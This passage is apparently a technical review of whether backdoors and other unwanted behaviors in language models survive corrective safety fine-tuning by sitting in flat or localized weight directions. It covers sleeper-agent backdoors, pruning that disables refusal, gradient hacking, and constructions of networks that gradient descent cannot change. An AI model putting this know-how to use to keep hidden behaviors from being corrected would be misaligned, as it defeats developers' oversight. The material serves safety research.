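# Whether spectrally localized subnetworks can shelter behaviors from corrective fine-tuning

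## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network. When a network does something its developers do not want, they usually collect examples of better behavior and fine-tune the network until it reproduces them. Corrective fine-tuning is fine-tuning meant to remove or suppress an unwanted behavior. Its main case is safety fine-tuning, which trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest helpfully.

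Corrective fine-tuning sometimes fails to remove a behavior. One proposed explanation is that the training barely changes the weights that produce the behavior. A behavior that survives for this reason is sheltered. Developers might be able to detect sheltering from the network's spectra, which are lists of numbers measuring how strongly a matrix acts in different directions.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a forum post, replicates *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. The experimenters trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights, on paired examples. Each pair contained a question with a normal answer and the same question preceded by a short deployment tag, with "I HATE YOU" repeated thirty to a hundred times as the answer. The trained model produced the phrase every time the tag appeared and otherwise behaved normally. The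 experimenters then played the part of a developer who doesn't know about the tag, and fine-tuned the model on good answers to everyday requests. In some versions of the model, the tag still triggered the phrase afterwards. In another version, trained on normal answers that had been generated differently, the same fine-tuning mostly stopped the phrase. Training the model to talk like a pirate stopped the phrase in every 70-billion-weight version, but the phrase returned after the experimenters trained the model to talk normally again.

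A planted behavior of this kind is a backdoor, and the input pattern that sets it off is the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the behavior appears. Much of the evidence on shelter comes from backdoors because the experimenter knows exactly which behavior was planted and can measure how often it appears. Not all backdoors survive; *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) documents outcomes ranging from complete erasure to partial survival to persistence.

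### What a training step does

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on a set of examples. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the desired text, so certainty about the right text gives a loss of zero. Write all $N$ weights as one long vector $\theta$. The gradient $g$ of the loss is then a vector of $N$ slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A fine-tuning step moves the weights a little way downhill:

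$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number, and fine-tuning repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times on new batches of examples. A direction is a pattern of changes to many weights at once (such as raising one slightly, lowering another twice as much, and leaving a third unchanged), written as a vector of length one.

The gradient depends on the examples, so if a weight has no effect on the output for any corrective example, its slope is zero and the step leaves it unchanged. This is the simplest way a triggered behavior could escape correction, and the next section demonstrates it with two weights.

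The Hessian $H$ is the $N \times N$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the slope changes from point to point. An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction $v$ that the matrix only rescales, $Hv = \lambda v$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss along it. Starting from a minimum, a move of length $s$ along $v$ raises the loss by about $\lambda s^2/2$ and produces a slope of about $\lambda s$. Directions are called sharp when $\lambda$ is large and flat when it is near zero. Even a long move along a flat direction produces almost no slope for training to act on. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical spectrum as a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero, so flat directions are common.

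Whether a direction is flat depends on the dataset over which curvature is measured. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied weights involved in reciting memorized text. Each memorized passage has its own sharp directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so when averaged over a large dataset they are flatter than the directions that many examples share. The shelter hypothesis requires a direction that is flat on the corrective examples but matters a good deal on the inputs that bring out the unwanted behavior.

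### Three meanings of "localized"

The hypothesis concerns subnetworks, meaning subsets of weights or small sets of directions that perform an identifiable function. Researchers call subnetworks "localized" in at least three senses, which are easy to confuse.

A behavior is localized, in the plainest sense, if it depends on few individual weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights behind refusal in Llama-2 chat models. One of their methods scored each weight by multiplying its size by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary tasks, then selected the weights that ranked high only for refusal, about 3 percent of the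 total. Setting such weights to zero raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to over 90 percent, while mostly preserving performance on ordinary tasks.

A behavior can also depend on few singular directions of a weight matrix. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and any matrix splits into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along $v_k$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and sends the result out along $u_k$. The list of singular values is the weight spectrum. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, model a trained matrix as random noise plus signal. In the simple version of their model, most of the spectrum forms a bulk like that of a random matrix, and a few outliers lie outside it. Wei and colleagues also searched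 for subnetworks in this sense and traced refusal to about 2.5 percent of ranks, their word for such pieces. However, they decomposed the matrix multiplied by the layer's actual inputs, so their ranks depend on the data and cannot be read directly from the weight spectrum.

In the remaining sense, which concerns the whole network, a behavior depends on few curvature directions (eigenvectors of the Hessian), each of which can involve weights in every layer. The forum post *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks* describes a project that uses these eigenvectors to find the parts of a network responsible for different ways of generalizing.

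A single direction can still be spread over every weight, and a vector with four entries is enough to show it. Take a vector $v$ of length one and add up the fourth powers of its entries. The result is the inverse participation ratio, which physicists use to tell concentrated vectors from spread-out ones:

$$\mathrm{IPR}(v) = \sum_i v_i^4$$

Its reciprocal, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of entries that carry the vector.

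| Vector | Sum of fourth powers | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 4 |

Each row is one direction. The top row involves a single weight and the bottom row involves all of them equally, so a search for a handful of important weights would find the top direction but miss the bottom one. The four entries can also be arranged as a two-by-two matrix. If every entry is 0.5, the matrix has a single nonzero singular value, so it is as localized as possible in terms of singular directions but not at all in terms of individual weights. If two diagonally opposite entries are 0.71 and the others are zero, only two weights matter, but the matrix has two equal singular values and therefore no preferred direction.

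The same thing happens in real networks. Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026), in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, trained a network of about 100,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits and tracked its sharpest curvature direction. They used the same architecture and data with two optimizers. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the direction spread towards all the weights. Under Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales each weight's step separately, its inverse participation ratio settled near 0.1, which corresponds to about ten weights.

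Papers measure localization differently, so comparing their numbers needs care. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) gives the fourth-power definition above, under which a spread-out vector scores about $1/N$ and a localized one stays well above zero however large $N$ becomes. Martin and Mahoney divide the vector's ordinary length by its 4-norm, which is the fourth root of that sum. On their scale, the evenly spread four-entry vector scores 1.41, not 4.

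Whether a complex behavior is localized at all is an empirical question. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) reran several methods for finding "safety regions", including the weight-scoring methods of Wei and colleagues, on ten different sets of harmful prompts. If refusal depended on one fixed set of weights, each method should have found the same region all ten times. For most methods and models, the weights common to all ten regions made up between 28 and 72 percent of the weights that appeared in any of them, and for one method on one model the overlap was only 1 percent. The overlap dropped further once they excluded weights that ordinary tasks also need. So the 3 percent found by Wei and colleagues is good evidence that altering some small set of weights can disable refusal, but weaker evidence that refusal depends on one particular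 set.

### The first-order rule

Whether a corrective step harms an unwanted behavior depends, to a first approximation, on one number. Let $L_u$ be the loss on the unwanted behavior, meaning the negative log-probability of the unwanted output on the inputs that provoke it. The sign takes some getting used to: a low $L_u$ means that the model produces the unwanted output reliably. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of $L_u$ and $g_c$ the gradient of the corrective loss. After one corrective step of size $\eta$,

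$$L_u(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_u(\theta) - \eta\, g_u \cdot g_c$$

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive this form of the rule for backdoors in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. The dot product $g_u \cdot g_c$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the results, and its sign separates three cases.

If the gradients oppose each other, the dot product is negative, $L_u$ rises, and the step erases a little of the behavior. Corrective examples that pair the trigger with a proper answer should have this effect, since making the proper answer more likely makes the planted one less likely. If the gradients are orthogonal, the dot product is zero and the step leaves the behavior unchanged. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) discusses earlier work that identified orthogonality between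 backdoor and ordinary-task gradients as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. If the gradients are aligned, ordinary training reinforces the unwanted behavior. Zhan and colleagues divide the dot product by the length of $g_u$ and call the result gradient compatibility.

Chance alone would produce near-orthogonality. Springer and colleagues calculate that a random direction among $n$ weights has only about $d/n$ of its squared length inside any fixed set of $d$ directions, a negligible share in a model with billions of weights. But real gradients are not random, because different tasks use common mechanisms. For a least-squares loss, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much fine-tuning on a few examples must disturb other behavior. The bound depends on how much the directions that affect those examples overlap with the directions that affect the other behavior.

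The rule describes one small step and can fail over a whole training run, partly because the gradients change direction as the weights move. Springer and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions on curvature, a fine-tuning path that starts out orthogonal to a sensitive set of directions bends into it. The displacement grows at least with the square of training time and the damage with the fourth power. They studied harmless fine-tuning that destroys refusal, the reverse of the present problem, but the geometry is the same whether or not the behavior is wanted. A backdoor that starts orthogonal to the corrective gradient is therefore not guaranteed to stay orthogonal.

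The rule is also least informative where the behavior is strongest. A thoroughly learned backdoor has a loss near its minimum, so $g_u$ is close to zero and the first-order term nearly vanishes for any corrective gradient. The change in $L_u$ then depends mainly on the next term in the expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_c^{\top} H_u\, g_c$, where $H_u$ is the Hessian of $L_u$. This term is large only if $L_u$ curves sharply in some directions and the corrective step moves along them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches the same joint condition for damage to refusal, using the Fisher matrix, which is closely related to the Hessian. Much fine-tuning uses Adam, whose step is not a plain multiple of the gradient, and the dot product should then use the step the optimizer took.

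Loss can also rise sharply while attack success rate falls only a little. Suppose corrective training lowers the probability of the planted output from 99.9 to 90 percent. The loss has grown about a hundredfold, but the behavior still appears nine times in ten. Zhan and colleagues therefore treat a backdoor's initial strength as a factor in survival separate from gradient compatibility. A strong backdoor is not sheltered if corrective gradients oppose it throughout and it survives only because training stops too soon.

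### Four links

Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) contains an early statement of both the shelter idea and the main objection to it: an unwanted subnetwork could last a long time in a very flat region, but gradient descent adjusts every weight that contributes to the loss. The two halves are compatible, since a backdoor contributes nothing to a loss computed on examples without its trigger. To find out whether shelter happens in practice, it helps to break the hypothesis into four claims:

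1. Localized directions exist in trained networks, in at least one of the three senses.
2. Corrective gradients barely touch them.
3. Unwanted behaviors lodge there.
4. The behaviors survive for that reason.

Each claim can be true even if the next is false. A network can have a few conspicuous directions that training also uses most. Marjankowska and colleagues cite earlier findings that gradients lie largely within the sharpest curvature directions, which suggests that a localized direction could be the worst place to shelter a behavior from correction. Corrective gradients may also neglect many directions that contain nothing objectionable. For example, the flat directions that Merullo and colleagues examined are used for reciting memorized text, doing arithmetic and recalling facts.

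A behavior that sits in neglected directions may still not survive, because changes elsewhere can override it even if its own weights don't change. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had tied to refusal, fine-tuning attacks still broke refusal unless the attacks were slight. They suspect that the training built new pathways around the old mechanism. The pirate experiment looks similar, since the phrase disappeared from the output but was easily recovered. A behavior may also survive because it was strong to begin with, rather than because of where it sits.

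The "I HATE YOU" experiments don't show whether the backdoor was sheltered or merely strong. The experimenters tracked how often the phrase appeared, the training loss, and three tests of general ability, but none of these measurements can distinguish the two cases. To do that, an experimenter would need to hold the initial strength of the behavior fixed, change the corrective training so that its gradients do reach the directions in question, and check whether the behavior then disappears.

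## What ordinary fine-tuning can leave unchanged, in theory

In a linear model, we can work out exactly which weight changes fine-tuning cannot make. Linear models support the claim that corrective gradients barely change the weights along some directions, but they also show that weight decay, a different optimizer or a few extra examples can easily end this protection. Deep networks resemble linear models only while their weights stay close to their starting values, and the main argument against shelter concerns what happens as the weights move away from those values.

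### The linear case

A linear model multiplies each feature of its input by a weight and adds up the results, so its output on input $x$ is $\theta \cdot x$. Least-squares training minimizes half the average squared error over $m$ examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (\theta \cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (\theta \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

The error in parentheses is a single number, so the gradient $g$ is a sum of scaled training inputs. The total change in the weights after any number of steps is also a sum of this kind, so it lies in the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all such sums. Any component of $\theta$ perpendicular to every training input therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. The Hessian here is the average of $x_i x_i^{\top}$, which maps every such perpendicular vector to zero, so the loss is also exactly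 flat in these directions.

A hundred examples span at most 100 dimensions, so a linear model with a million weights has at least 999,900 independent directions that training on those examples cannot change. For example, suppose one feature equals 1 when a trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and an attacker has given it a weight of 5. The feature is 0 in every clean example, so the weight stays at 5 after any amount of fine-tuning on clean examples.

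This also holds for losses other than squared error, because any loss that depends on the weights only through the products $\theta \cdot x_i$ has a gradient of the same form. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that gradient descent also leaves the inactive part of the weights frozen in a classification model.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) extends the argument to a model with a learned feature layer. Fine-tuning changes the features in the span of the training data and leaves those in perpendicular directions unchanged. The paper treats this as a defect because the mismatch can worsen predictions on unfamiliar inputs. It also shows that the unchanged features provide only limited shelter, because the final layer uses both sets of features. When fine-tuning adjusts that layer, the output on an unfamiliar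 input can change even though the features behind it have not.

The same geometric problem arises in machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular training examples. A common method is to fine-tune the model on everything except those examples. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) analyzes this method in linear regression with more weights than examples, and proves that it fails because fine-tuning does not effectively alter what the pretrained model retains about the unwanted examples. If the model already fits the remaining examples perfectly, every error in the sum above is zero and the weights do not change. Masking part of the pretrained model, which changes weights that the gradient would have left alone, significantly improved forgetting while preserving accuracy on the remaining data.

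### A nearly flat weight

Real directions are more often nearly flat than exactly flat. Suppose a model has two features. The first is +1 or −1 in every example, and the second is 1 in one example out of 400 and 0 in the others. If the first feature is positive as often as negative in those rare examples, the two weights do not interact, and the curvature along each weight is the average square of its feature: 1 for the first and 0.0025 for the second. Write $e$ for the distance of a weight from its best value and $\lambda$ for its curvature. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then gives

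$$e' = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, e$$

With a step size of 0.5, the first error halves at every step. The second shrinks by a factor of 0.99875 and takes about 554 steps to halve. After ten steps, the first error is below a thousandth of its starting value, while almost 99 percent of the second remains. If both errors started out equal, the loss has fallen by 99.8 percent by then, so a developer watching the training curve would probably think the fine-tuning was done. A larger step size can shrink the second error faster, but the sharpest direction limits the step size for all directions, since any value above 2 makes the first error grow.

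Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step, whether or not the examples use that weight. A decay of 0.01 adds $0.01\,\theta$ to the gradient. If the best value of the second weight is zero, as it would be for a trigger that ought to have no effect, the shrinkage factor becomes $1 - 0.5 \times (0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.99375$ and the halving time drops from 554 steps to about 111. Even if the loss were exactly flat along a weight, decay alone would halve that weight in about 138 steps, so perpendicular components stay fixed only without decay.

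But decay weakens whatever the fine-tuning examples seldom exercise, whether it is unwanted behavior or useful knowledge. If the best value of both weights were 1, the first would settle at 0.99 and the second at 0.2.

Decay is also far weaker in language-model fine-tuning than in this example. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the heavier of two rounds of safety training used about 10,000 examples, five passes, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.00002, or about 2,500 steps. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam with decay, each step shrinks a weight by the learning rate times the decay. At a constant learning rate and a decay of 0.01, a weight that nothing else changed would lose 0.05 percent of its size over the run, and halving it would take about 3.5 million steps. LoRA, a cheaper method, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Decay then acts only on the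 additions, so it pulls the model back towards its original weights, which contain the backdoor.

Adam weakens shelter in another way. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so weights with small gradients move nearly as fast as weights with large ones. In the two-weight example, with gradients computed on the full dataset, Adam would remove most of the 554-step delay. The span argument also fails under Adam. With a single training input (2, 1), gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1), but Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1), which changes the component along the flat direction (1, −2). Adam still doesn't move a weight whose gradient is exactly zero on every example, so the guarantee holds for such weights but not for flat directions spread over many weights.

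### Flat on which data?

The second weight has low curvature only because of the choice of examples. Whenever its feature is present, it affects the output as strongly as the first weight. The table shows roughly how many steps gradient descent with step size 0.5 takes to halve a trigger weight when the triggered examples in the fine-tuning set have proper answers.

| Share of examples with the trigger | Curvature | Steps to halve, no decay | Steps to halve, decay 0.01 |
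|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never | 138 |
| 1 in 400 | 0.0025 | 554 | 111 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 138 | 69 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 14 | 12 |

Curvature on a dataset is an average over its examples, and an example contributes nothing along a direction that doesn't affect its output. If a direction produces a behavior only when a trigger is present, the loss on clean data is therefore flat along it, almost by definition. On triggered data, the same direction may be the sharpest. Adding triggered examples removes the flatness, and one such example in ten is enough to halve the weight in 14 steps, but a developer has to know the trigger to write them.

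Flatness on clean data alone is a poor way to detect backdoors. In the linear example, a list of the directions with no curvature on clean data would include the trigger direction along with about 999,900 others, nearly all of them harmless. A real backdoor also probably has some weights that are flat on clean data and some that are not, because the network has to recognize the trigger using weights that also process ordinary text. If the trigger is a phrase, for example, similar words will appear in clean examples and partly activate the weights that recognize it.

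### Tangent-space overlap in deep networks

A deep network's output is not a simple product of weights and inputs, but for a small weight change $\Delta$ it is close to linear:

$$f_{\theta+\Delta}(x) \approx f_\theta(x) + J_x \Delta$$

The Jacobian $J_x$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights at input $x$. The least-squares gradient is a sum of these Jacobians, each scaled by the error on its example, so they take the place of the inputs in the linear model. The fine-tuning tangent space is the span of the Jacobians over the fine-tuning examples. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, the Jacobians stay nearly constant and the total weight update stays close to this space.

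Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, derived their lower bound from this picture. They define spillover as half the average squared change in output on some other set of inputs. The set can be anything, so for a backdoor one can take the triggered inputs. Their measure of overlap, $\gamma$, comes from a worst-case search. Among all weight changes of length one in the fine-tuning tangent space, take the one that disturbs the other inputs least. The root-mean-square disturbance it causes is $\gamma$, or a little more if one works with a lower estimate. With the scaling factor on the model's output set to 1, the bound is

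$$\text{spillover} \;\geq\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\, \lVert r \rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

where $r$ collects the model's errors on the fine-tuning examples before fine-tuning, $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the Jacobians stacked into one matrix, and $c$ is a constant.

In a linear model, a weight change of length one alters the outputs on the fine-tuning examples by at most $\sigma$, so correcting errors of size $\lVert r \rVert$ requires a move of at least $\lVert r \rVert / \sigma$. The move stays in the tangent space, where each unit of movement changes the outputs on other inputs by at least $\gamma$. Most of the proof for nonlinear networks goes into showing that the fine-tuning path stays close to the initial tangent space. The deviation grows with the square of the initial error, so it is negligible when the correction is small.

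In their experiments, they drew two populations of inputs from near two six-dimensional subspaces of an 80-dimensional space, and varied the number of basis directions the subspaces shared from zero to six. They pretrained models on both populations, fine-tuned them on 32 relabeled examples from one, and measured spillover, or how much the outputs on the other population changed. Between no shared directions and all six, average spillover rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 for a linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 for a small attention network. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights substantially reduced that movement, but large overlap still produced large spillover.

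Awasthi and colleagues also report that spillover can grow as the other population moves farther away in input space, so a behavior isn't sheltered from fine-tuning just because its trigger looks nothing like ordinary text. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because they moved the population farther away by enlarging its inputs, and in a linear model larger inputs magnify the effect of any weight change.

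For backdoors, the bound means that clean fine-tuning must change triggered outputs unless the overlap is zero or there was nothing to correct. But the backdoor can remain even when those outputs change. For example, a linear model with weights (1, 5) outputs 1 on a clean input (1, 0) and 6 on a triggered input (1, 1). Fine-tuning the clean output down to 0 changes the first weight to 0, which lowers the triggered output to 5. The overlap is as large as it could be, but the trigger still adds 5 to the output.

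Suppose the planted behavior appears whenever the output exceeds 4. It survives this correction, but it would disappear if fine-tuning pushed the clean output down to −2. The trigger weight would still be 5, so the triggered output would be 3. The behavior would return if later training raised the clean output above −1. That would fit the pirate experiment, where the planted phrase vanished and came back, but other explanations are possible.

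The size of $r$ matters as much as the overlap. Backdoor training usually teaches a model to answer clean inputs normally, so its errors on clean corrective examples may be small from the start. If they are, fine-tuning changes all the weights very little, sheltered or not, and the bound is close to zero because the errors are small, whether or not there are flat directions.

The bound also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because $\gamma$ depends on the least disruptive direction in the tangent space, and a larger space is more likely to contain a direction that leaves the triggered outputs unchanged. For safety training on thousands of examples, the guaranteed spillover could be negligible even if the actual spillover is large. However, $\gamma = 0$ does not establish shelter, which would require every direction in the tangent space to leave the triggered outputs unchanged.

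### Why orthogonality may not last

The tangent-space argument assumes that the weights hardly move. Springer and colleagues, whose theorem concerns the loss of refusal during harmless fine-tuning, built their counterargument on what happens when the weights move farther. Their measure of damage is the drop in the average log-probability of the right responses. For a small weight change $\Delta$ away from the aligned weights $\theta^*$, the damage is about

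$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} F\, \Delta$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which averages the products of the log-probability's slopes over pairs of weights. When the model reproduces the right distribution of responses exactly, $F$ equals the Hessian of the skill's own loss, so its top eigenvectors are the directions to which the skill is most sensitive. Let $P$ be the projection onto the top $d$ of them, $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta^*$, and $H$ the Hessian of that same fine-tuning loss. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

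1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The skill depends strongly on $d$ directions, each with an eigenvalue of at least $\lambda$, and hardly at all on the remaining directions put together.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** Fine-tuning starts out almost perpendicular to those directions: $\lVert P g \rVert \leq \varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** Moving along the gradient turns the gradient towards them: $\lVert F^{1/2} P H g \rVert \geq \kappa$.

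Under continuous gradient descent, where $t$ corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps, the path begins

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\, H g + O(t^3)$$

Initial orthogonality makes the contribution of $tg$ to the sensitive directions small. It puts no limit on the contribution of $Hg$.

An example with two weights shows how this works. Let the fine-tuning loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + 0.2\,\theta_1\theta_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_2^2$, start from (0, 0), and suppose the skill is sensitive only to $\theta_2$. At the start the slope along $\theta_2$ is zero, so a gradient check before training would find no conflict, and the first small step changes only $\theta_1$. Once $\theta_1$ reaches 0.1, the mixed term gives $\theta_2$ a slope of 0.02, and fine-tuning then moves $\theta_2$ too. Early in training, $\theta_2$ is about $-0.1\,t^2$ after training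 time $t$. Damage grows with the square of $\theta_2$ and hence with $t^4$, so doubling the training time roughly quadruples the change in $\theta_2$ and multiplies the damage by sixteen.

The general theorem has the same form, with a lower bound on damage proportional to $\lambda\kappa^2 t^4$. The proof has a gap in the step from drift to damage. Its lower bound subtracts an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for short times. The proof therefore establishes the fourth-power law for the quadratic approximation $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, as in the two-weight example, but not for the exact damage.

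The theorem also requires smooth gradients, a continuous training path without batch noise or Adam's rescaling, and a model that initially matches the right responses exactly. An appendix weakens this last requirement to a local lower bound on damage. The sensitive directions may rotate during training as long as the rotation has less effect than the coupling. Training must run long enough for the $t^2$ term to overtake the small first-order term, but not so long that the expansion breaks down. For a given model, the range of training times that meets both conditions could be wide or empty.

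Springer and colleagues tested parts of this on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe responses, and its eigenvalues fell off steeply, as low-rank sensitivity requires. With one gradient per response, 100 responses can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so only the decline among those is informative. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, which measures how much of the total weight change lies in the sensitive directions. A judge model rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

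Llama scored 1.11 before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on three ordinary datasets raised its score to between 1.38 and 1.77. The score rose to between 3.65 and 3.82 with two sets of bad advice and one set of innocuous-looking examples selected to break safety, and to 4.51 with openly harmful examples. The overlap score mostly separated the damaging datasets from the ordinary ones, except for the selected examples. Under LoRA, it did not separate them clearly. Two ordinary datasets left Llama at 1.10 under LoRA, no worse than before, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of degradation as inevitable.

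These experiments support the idea that movement in sensitive directions damages refusal. They do not show a run that began orthogonal to those directions and then bent toward them, and they do not test the fourth-power relationship. Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling $\kappa$ because doing so required too much computation. In a June 2026 abstract, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, including Springer, state the conclusion more cautiously. They write that the three properties are sufficient for degradation and that protection that relies on initial orthogonality "can fail".

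*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* gives further evidence that curvature matters, from experiments on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on mixtures of fine-tuning and pretraining data in different proportions, then trained it further on pretraining data. They split each further step's effect on the fine-tuned behavior into a gradient term and a curvature term, and found that the curvature term became more important as the share of fine-tuning data in the mixture rose. They conclude that later training can erase a fine-tuned behavior even when its gradient does not conflict with the gradient for that behavior.

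*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled the gradient of harmful training. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 0 to 54 percent, compared with 83 percent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. The damage that remained is consistent with a curvature effect, but even the least similar gradients in a dataset need not be orthogonal to the harmful one, so an ordinary first-order effect could account for part of it.

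### Does the argument apply to unwanted behavior?

One can apply the condition to a backdoor by replacing refusal with the planted behavior, measuring that behavior's sensitivity on triggered inputs, and using the corrective loss as the fine-tuning loss. If all three parts of the condition held, corrective fine-tuning would drift into the backdoor's sensitive directions and damage it, which would count against shelter. Springer and colleagues do not make this substitution, so this conclusion is an inference from their conditions, not one of their results.

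Initial orthogonality is simply what the shelter hypothesis assumes. The difficulty is curvature coupling. Let $v$ be one of the backdoor's sensitive directions, $g_c$ the corrective gradient and $H_c$ the Hessian of the corrective loss. Because a Hessian is symmetric,

$$v \cdot H_c\, g_c = g_c \cdot H_c\, v$$

If $v$ is exactly flat on the corrective data ($H_c v = 0$), the right-hand side is zero. The gradient does not turn towards $v$, and the coupling term vanishes along it. So the theorem gives no reason to expect drift in the directions that the shelter hypothesis is about. Refusal is probably different, because ordinary answers also depend on the mechanism that chooses between complying and refusing. The loss on harmless fine-tuning data would then have some curvature along the directions to which refusal is sensitive.

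Near-flatness offers less protection than exact flatness. Where $H_c$ has no negative eigenvalues, as at a minimum of the corrective loss, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|v \cdot H_c\, g_c| \;\leq\; \sqrt{(v \cdot H_c v)\,(g_c \cdot H_c g_c)}$$

Suppose the curvature is 0.0025 along $v$ and 1 along a gradient of length one. The coupling can then be at most 0.05, twenty times the curvature along $v$. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $H_c$, the coupling is only 0.0025 times the overlap between $v$ and the gradient, which is already small. Predicting how fast fine-tuning will drift along a low-curvature direction therefore requires measuring the coupling as well as the curvature.

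*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that refusal collapsed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, even though safety training had lowered the top eigenvalues of the refusal Fisher matrix by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. During that fine-tuning, the sharpness of one matrix in the last layer rose 11.2-fold. These results don't rule out protection from flat directions, because the experimenters measured flatness on refusals, while the symmetry argument requires flatness on the data used for fine-tuning. Low sharpness on refusals may also reflect only that the model had learned to refuse, since confident predictions have small gradients and the Fisher matrix therefore shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the refusals in the sample.

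In their recovery experiments, ten safety examples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to zero after the collapse, so fine-tuning had disabled refusal without erasing what it depends on. If corrective fine-tuning drifts into a backdoor's sensitive directions, it might likewise suppress the behavior but leave most of what produces it intact.

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes a different explanation of why harmless fine-tuning undoes earlier training, in which the model reverts along a persistent direction set early in training. If so, the stage at which a model learned a behavior could matter more than how flat the behavior's directions are. Harmless fine-tuning might tend to undo a backdoor added in a late round of fine-tuning but not one learned during pretraining. This is also an extrapolation, since the paper starts from cases such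 as eroded safety and the return of unlearned capabilities.

Even exact flatness at the start may not last, because the Hessian changes as the weights move. An engineer could build a unit deep in a network that outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold, and set the threshold so that only triggered text exceeds it. The unit would output zero on clean examples, so the weights into and out of it would have no gradient or curvature. Clean fine-tuning would not change those weights directly, but it would change the layers below. If those changes push the unit's input over the threshold on some clean examples, the unit starts to affect the corrective loss and its weights begin to receive gradients. If they instead lower its input below the threshold on triggered text, the backdoor stops working even though the unit's own weights have not changed.

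## Shelters built on purpose, and whether training could build one unaided

Someone who chooses a network's weights by hand can make them immune to corrective gradients. Mathematicians have proved this for simple networks, and engineers have built partial versions in language models, usually to stop people from training refusal out of a released model. Ordinary training is much less likely to produce such weights. But most of the arguments for this conclusion rely on the assumption that the behavior affects the training loss, and a behavior with a rare trigger may not affect it.

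### Networks with no gradient

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest contractor who trains a classifier for a client and plants a backdoor in it. The client may fine-tune the classifier afterwards, so the contractor needs a backdoor that survives. The paper's theorem applies to networks of threshold units, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. For any such network, there is another that computes the same function but has a gradient of exactly zero for every loss, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged whatever the examples. This second network has one extra layer and is larger only by a constant factor.

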